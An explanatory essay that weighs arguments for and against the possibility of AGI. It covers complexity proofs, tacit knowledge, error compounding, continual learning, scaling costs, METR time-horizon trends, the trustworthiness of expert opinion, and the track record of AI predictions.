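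The proof that even this is intractable works by contradiction and starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a supply of strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. For intuition, suppose the labels come from a good cipher. Anyone with the key can predict all of them, but to everyone else they look like coin tosses.

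Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always solved her problem. You could give it the labeled strings as if they were situations and behaviors, then test the resulting program on new strings. If that program beat chance after several attempts, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. You would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so her method can't exist. The argument relies on an assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved that conjecture, but most experts believe it.

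*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behavior, while the proof requires one that works on any data a computer can quickly generate. That includes data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves say has "no special connection to human cognition". The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns human behavior well but fails on ciphers, which would be enough for her.

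Guerzhoy shows how flawed the proof is by replacing "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks were doing well by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. Similarly, timetabling is intractable in general, but schools produce a timetable every year because real timetabling problems have a helpful structure. Human behavior also has a great deal of structure, and a learning method can be suited to it.

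Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behavior includes patterns as hard to learn as a cipher. It is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary procedures, and learning gets easier if the data include their written steps. In the extreme case, a person encodes messages with a secret list of random numbers. Nobody, human or machine, could learn to predict the result, so failing to do so doesn't indicate a lack of intelligence.

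van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard, and that anyone who thinks otherwise isn't testing them critically enough. This is hard to accept. Predicting what a person will write next is a way of predicting human behavior, and a model that got only one token in three right, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would beat chance more than 16,000 times over. They could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations get more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't contradict it. That is true, but then the theorem doesn't show that today's systems fail, either.

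Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution, which produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was intractable, then either the assumption behind the proof is false or something extremely unlikely happened. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution, unlike Dr. Ingenia, did not have to match a given set of behaviors. But AGI doesn't have to match one either. A system that cured diseases and ran companies in ways no person would have thought of might not behave much like a human and still count as AGI by most definitions.

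Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved that machines can learn human behavior. His reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. The question is as open as it was before the theorem, and that is still a good answer to anyone who says that AGI is mathematically inevitable.

### Skills that nobody can put into words

Hubert Dreyfus had a less formal reason for thinking that AI would fail. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, studied how people become experts. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually can't state a rule for it. Dreyfus thought most intelligence was like this. Rules also have exceptions, and if you needed another rule to recognize each exception, and another to apply that rule, you would never get started.

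This was a very good criticism of the AI of the time, which consisted largely of rules programmers had written by hand. In his 2026 book, *Turing's Mistake*, Peter Denning gives the example of the Cyc project, according to Taylor & Francis' announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. The project spent 40 years entering common-sense facts into a database, but 25 million entries still weren't enough to make a program an expert.

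Denning thinks the problem goes back to two claims he finds in Turing's work: that intelligence can exist without a body, and that an imitation game can confirm that a machine is intelligent. He argues that a computer can only process what someone has encoded in a form it can recognize, and that people can't encode their tacit knowledge, meaning what they know but can't express. This includes common sense, feelings, culture and performance skills. A great violinist can't tell a student how to play beautifully, so in his view she can't tell a machine either.

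The argument is weakest where it infers that no machine can acquire knowledge that nobody can state. Nobody can state how to tell a cat from a small dog, but neural networks learn to do it from labeled photographs. They can learn physical skills, too. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich trained a small drone by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, and it won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Its designers hadn't written down how to take a corner. If neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read, as Denning concedes, then tacit knowledge as such isn't beyond machines.

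Denning can still say that the knowledge won't be *human*. A robot violinist wouldn't know how it feels to play, and a model that has never lived in a community may miss what a remark means there. Dreyfus made a similar argument about neural networks in 1992. He accepted that they avoided his objection to rule-based AI, but thought a network would need a body, needs and surroundings like ours to generalize as people do. The odd mistakes that models still make suggest that he was partly right. But a system that generalized differently could still be very capable, and Denning expects this. He warns that networks of automated machines could cause severe harm without reaching human-level intelligence.

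Denning's prediction that language models won't achieve the aim of the Turing test, which he defines as showing machine thought "indistinguishable from human thought", already looks doubtful. Judges in the 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real people. Denning doesn't think passing the test proves intelligence, so he shouldn't count failing it against the models.

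### Is the mind too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT came out, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible.

1. To reach AGI, engineers would have to build a computer model that does what the human mind and nervous system do.
2. A computer can run only mathematical models.
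3. The mind is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a system of that kind well enough.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean one whose behavior depends on its surroundings and whose rules change over time, like an economy or an ecosystem. Samples of its past are therefore a poor guide to its future. Past observations are a better guide for the planets, because the laws that govern them today also governed them a thousand years ago.

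Step 3 is reasonable if it means exact prediction, since nobody will ever forecast a conversation word for word. Step 1 is doubtful, because doing what a mind does isn't the same as predicting a mind. A chess program beats the world champion even though it can't predict his moves. Similarly, a chatbot can give a sensible reply to what you just said without predicting what you will say next week.

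Landgrebe and Smith gave conversation as one of their main examples of something machines would never master. Chatbots aren't perfect at it, but hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, and the argument gave no reason to expect that. The second edition of their book came out in 2025 with the same title. If an argument rules out something that then mostly happens, at least one of its premises is probably wrong, even if its defenders can say that machines haven't really mastered conversation.

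### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines will eventually be as intelligent as people. He just doesn't think that language models will get them there. In talks from 2023 on, he pointed out that a model writes one token after another. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off track, and that the model can't get back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

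(1 − e)ⁿ.

At 99% reliability per step, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100 steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of no error in 100 steps | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but neither assumption fits language models well. The risk of error varies from token to token. Most tokens, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket, are nearly determined by the context, so the risk is concentrated in the few places where several continuations are plausible. If only five tokens out of 100 carry a 1% risk, the chance of making no error is about 95%.

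Models can also correct their own mistakes. A reasoning model often writes that its last step looks wrong and tries another, and a model that writes code can run it and read the error message. If a model catches nine out of ten errors in time, its effective error rate falls tenfold, which moves it down one row in the table. By checking each step, models have solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

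But a model can only correct an error it notices. In Google's test of easy questions, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and neither rechecking the answer nor taking a vote among several attempts would help with those. LeCun's formula is therefore a fair description of long tasks without feedback, but it fails as a general limit on language models because e can fall.

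LeCun's broader argument is that people get most of their knowledge of the physical world from sensory experience, whereas large language models learn from text. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text a large language model trains on. Blind children grow up just as intelligent on much less data, so sight can't be essential, but they do have touch, sound and movement. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems to predict what will happen in the world instead of the next word.

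### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he considered language models a dead end. He argued that they learn what people have said, when they should learn what their own actions lead to. A squirrel has goals, tries things and notices when the results surprise it. Sutton thought that anyone who understood how a squirrel does this would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

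A chatbot's parameters usually stay fixed once developers release it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Continual learning would remove this limit, but it is hard for neural networks. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, and a network can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler model's. When they kept resetting a tiny share of the network's least useful units, it went on learning, so the loss of learning ability doesn't seem to be inherent to neural networks.

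Developers have partial substitutes for continual learning. A chatbot can keep notes and read them later, and companies release retrained models every few months. Notes work well for facts but much less well for skills. A person couldn't learn the violin just by reading notes, for example. Reinforcement learning against automatic checks also addresses part of Sutton's complaint, because the model tries something and learns from the result. But this training happens mostly before release, on problems that developers have set up.

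Models also need far more examples than people do, and not only to learn language. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, was first trained on 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is 18 years of nonstop play, and it then practiced against itself for much longer. This hardly matters in subjects where text is plentiful or a computer can generate practice problems, but it matters a lot for a rare disease or the habits of a particular firm, which may offer only a few dozen examples.

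Sutton probably has the best argument that something important is missing from current systems, but it isn't an argument against AGI, which he expects people to build. He thinks they will need a different method, and how long that would take depends on how much of the current one they can keep.

### Data, computing power and money

Progress could also stop because it gets too expensive. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a language model's average penalty in training falls smoothly as computing power C rises, roughly in proportion to

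C^(−0.05).

With ten times the computing power, the penalty falls by only 11%. Halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power.

Human text is limited as well. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Cost is another limit. Also in 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate a single run would cost $1 trillion by about 2035, which no company could pay, so spending can't keep growing this fast for much longer, regardless of how AI develops.

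These limits do not settle the matter, because progress does not come only from making everything bigger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, so most of these much stronger models needed at most about five times as many operations as GPT-4.

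Kaplan also notes that the penalty on predicted text measures only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning. The curve from 2020 therefore does not reflect much of what has changed since. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because a model can practice on new problems as long as something can check the answers.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas. Nobody knows how many good algorithmic ideas remain. Anyone who predicts that progress will stall has to explain why ideas will run out along with text and money, and the usual calculations cover only text and money.

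### How fast models are improving

Epoch AI's measurements don't support the argument that present methods have stalled. In April, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, mainly because of reasoning models.

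The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, by how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20 that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

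LeCun's formula can convert these horizons into error rates. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, a one-hour horizon would mean a 98.9% chance of getting through each minute, and a 27-hour horizon would mean a 99.96% chance. This implies that the error rate fell about 27-fold in 20 months, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

Most work requires succeeding more than half the time, and the formula also shows how much shorter the time horizon is at higher success rates. With a constant error rate, the same model would have an 80% horizon of about nine hours and a 99% horizon of only 23 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, nobody has measured a 99% horizon because it would take many more tasks, but the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If the trend at 99% is similar too,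 the 99% horizon is growing at about the same rate as the 50% horizon and is about two years behind it.

AI may also be speeding up the research that produces it. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate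 is even roughly right, though, critics of present methods have less and less time before those methods change.

### What the trends cannot show

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours by about the fall of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and a similar one has already failed. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that horizons would reach 11,136 hours by the end of the year if they doubled every month, though it called this unlikely. That is about 400 times the November figure of 27 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* came much closer with a more cautious forecast. Early in 2026, it guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, based on several years of data instead of a few months.

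Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in January that its test included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but that it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Models also performed substantially worse when researchers judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially or stalling, because there is no proper scale for measuring it. One degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but capability has no unit like this. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 100 hours to 200. This problem applies to the claims of both optimists and skeptics, but not to the observation that models now complete tasks they recently couldn't.

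The most important gap is in work that is hard to score. Training rewards models for answers that a program can check, so they should improve fastest on checkable tasks, which also make up most tests. METR has begun to test harder-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, a skill similar to choosing good problems, which mathematicians still find lacking in AI.

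Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The evidence therefore shows lower performance on those tasks and less certainty about the pace of improvement, but not a limit. The time horizons come mainly from tasks with checkable answers, so they can't refute a skeptic who expects AI to keep excelling at mathematics and code but remain mediocre at judgment.

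### Can anyone forecast AGI?

Emily Bender's criticism applies to both sides of this argument. In her January 2026 article, she describes intelligence as an ill-defined concept rooted in race science and in the idea that a single number can represent a person's mental abilities. She says that defining AI by human abilities doesn't help, because it leaves open whether a system must do *something* that only people could do before or *anything* that people can do, and what counts as something people can do.

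She also distinguishes three things that researchers call generalization. The first is when a system works on new data of the kind it was trained on. The second is when one type of algorithm is useful for many different tasks, with separate training for each. The third is when a single system learns as flexibly as people do. She thinks researchers have passed off large datasets and varied collections of tests as evidence of the third.

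If Bender is right, the concept of AGI is too vague for "AGI by 2030" to turn out true or false. People would still be arguing in 2031 about whether it had happened, just as they already disagree about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president thinks is AGI and many experts don't. But "AGI will never be reached" would be too vague for the same reason, so Bender's point doesn't support Landgrebe and Smith.

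People can forecast particular abilities without agreeing on what "intelligence" or "AGI" means. For example, they can predict when a model will complete a month-long software project or learn a new job from a few weeks' experience. Marcus and Brundage chose ten specific tasks for their bet, so it will have a winner at the end of 2027 even if there is still no agreed definition of AGI.

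## How much weight should a famous scientist's opinion carry?

Until bets like that one are settled, most people have to rely on experts, and the best-known experts disagree. Michio Kaku called chatbots glorified tape recorders in August 2023, and two months later Geoffrey Hinton said that they understand. Going by reputation doesn't help much, because both men are eminent and an interviewer can find an eminent scientist with almost any view of AI.

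Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics can also mislead people into thinking this is a disagreement between two physicists. He won it for his work on neural networks.

### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls experts epistemic trespassers when they pass judgment in another field where they lack the evidence, the skill, or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects.

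Trespassing is hard to avoid with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, finding out what killed the dinosaurs takes geology and climatology as well as paleontology. Whether generative AI is intelligent is also a hybridized question. Physics can help only with small parts of it, namely what quantum computers can do and whether a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. Computer scientists study how models produce text, how much of it they copy and which tasks they can do. Psychologists know how to test minds that can't explain themselves, and how often people make the same mistakes as models. What would count as understanding is mostly a question for philosophers, though linguists also study meaning.

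By this standard, Kaku, a string theorist, was trespassing when he said that chatbots splice text together. His claims about quantum computers were closer to his field, but they were the weakest part of his case. Hinton is as expert as anyone on how neural networks learn, but he was trespassing when he argued that a model that notices a test must be conscious. Jensen Huang's expertise is in chips, so he was also trespassing when he agreed that AGI had arrived. Emily Bender writes about meaning as an expert, but she goes outside her field when she plays down AI's results in mathematics.

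Ballantyne argues that people who realize they are trespassing should become less confident, unless they have a good defense. One defense is that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as with astrology. Another is that evidence from one's own field settles the matter. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is of this second kind, because if it worked, no experiment on language models could show that computers understand. Ballantyne thinks evidence this strong is rare, since people don't usually keep debating a question that somebody has settled.

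The defense Ballantyne expects to hear most often is that skills transfer, and sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had first learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit the target again than the others did. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he measured how language models improve with computing power, and his mathematics was useful in both fields. But he also did the experiments, which gave him evidence that a physicist with only the mathematics would lack.

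The economics blogger Noah Smith challenges this account in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who decides where a field's boundaries are. That is hard to settle for AI, because computer scientists could claim intelligence as their subject, and so could psychologists, who have been measuring it for more than a century. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but must also know whom to defer to and take the existing debate seriously. Even without technical knowledge, a reader can partly judge whether a scientist has done this. For example, Penrose published a detailed reply to nine critics, which is a good sign even though most logicians still reject his argument.

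### What specialists think

The most quoted survey of specialists comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people who worked mainly in universities and 19% from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of respondents were students. 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

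Someone could give that answer and still expect a different method to produce AGI within ten years, so the 76% didn't necessarily think AGI was far away. The answer also depends on what respondents took "current" to mean. AAAI's panel prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning counted as scaling. The sample may also be smaller than it looks, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people.

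The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting other events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May of that year for when AGI might arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

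Small changes in a question's wording can move such dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. That question was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

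The review also points out that experts have no track record on AGI. They are starting to have one on smaller questions, and so far their forecasts have been too cautious. The institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon METR would report for software tasks at 80% success. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, but METR's November results already suggest roughly nine.

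In an earlier round, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The proof doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but it came 14 years before 2040, which suggests that the experts expected slower progress. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

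O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, doubt that surveys should treat researchers as forecasters. They cite sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that applies to AI, great confidence from someone who doesn't work on it directly is a reason for caution. In summer 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers about their attitudes, including what worried them most. One answered that people don't recognize that "current AI is not intelligent", so Kaku's opinion has some support among specialists.

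### Predictions and what happened

Past predictions show how well confident people have done. These six are well known, and each can be checked.

| Who and when | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers, November 1957 | Within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Wrong. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Hubert Dreyfus, December 1965 | No chess program could play even at amateur level | Out of date by 1967, when the program Mac Hack beat him |
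| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | Deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about five years |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong. GPT-4 could answer this in 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, March 2024 | 2024 would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to hallucination | Right. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and models still hallucinate |
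| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |

Expertise did not guarantee accurate predictions about AI. Simon, Newell, Hinton and LeCun all won the Turing Award, and each made a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but it happened 30 years later than they predicted. LeCun was wrong about what was possible. Marcus did best, with a modest forecast that looked less than a year ahead. He also predicted no massive advance in 2024, but whether he was right is debatable because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

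The exact wording of a prediction matters too. Dreyfus maintained that he had only described the chess programs of the time, though people often remember him as predicting that computers would never play good chess. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's forecast as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. Hinton did say that people should stop training radiologists, but a program can read scans better than radiologists without making them obsolete, because they do other work too.

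By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Only one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, and careful forecasts rarely make headlines, so the 20% success rate doesn't show how often optimists are right.

Deadlines also distort the record. Suppose ten people predict the same breakthrough, one by the end of each year from 2021 to 2030. If it comes in mid-2030, a scorecard from the end of 2029 will show nine misses and no hits, although the tenth person is about to be right. Early scorecards therefore make optimists look worse than they are. A skeptic's claim that machines will *never* do something has no deadline, so events can only prove it wrong, and every such claim that gets settled counts as a miss.

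### Money and reputation

Both sides can gain by exaggerating. In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, so they benefit directly if investors believe AGI is near. Critics have much less money at stake, but they can sell books, newsletters and talks, and a critic who concedes too much may lose an audience. Researchers can also have an interest in a rival method, as LeCun does, because his new company will do better if he is right about the limits of language models.

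None of this shows that anyone is wrong. Ballantyne notes that vitamin C manufacturers funded Pauling's campaign, but the medical studies refuted him, and would have done so even if he had paid for the campaign himself. LeCun was making his argument for years before he started the company, so the company can hardly be the reason for it.

An incentive is more useful as a reason to look closely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the 2023 researcher survey for the framing of its questions and for its funding links to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Only the criticism of the framing bears directly on the results. Anyone can check it by reading the questions, and the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts shows that framing did matter.

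Incentives are also a poor guide to what people will say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A theory that treats praise as advertising, and warnings too because they make the product sound powerful, fits anything an employee might say, so it can't help a reader decide what to believe.

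### Questions a reader can ask

A reader who can't follow the technical arguments can still judge whether a claim is specific enough to test. Kaku's remark about splicing is fairly specific, because researchers can check it by searching a model's training texts. The claim that "AI doesn't really think" is too vague to test unless the speaker explains what thinking would involve.

It also helps to ask which system and what date a claim refers to. A reader can often check an old criticism by giving a newer model the same question. A forecast needs a definition as well as a date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objects that it doesn't define AGI. The review does grade its own forecasts, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right,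 five as partly right and three as wrong, but this one will be hard to grade fairly without a definition.

Finally, a reader can ask what would count against the claim. Tim Maudlin holds that no output could show that a system quite unlike a human was intelligent. His position is consistent, but we can't use it to predict what the next model will be able to do. Marcus and Miles Brundage, by contrast, wrote down ten tasks and a deadline, so anyone can check who was right without knowing how a language model works.
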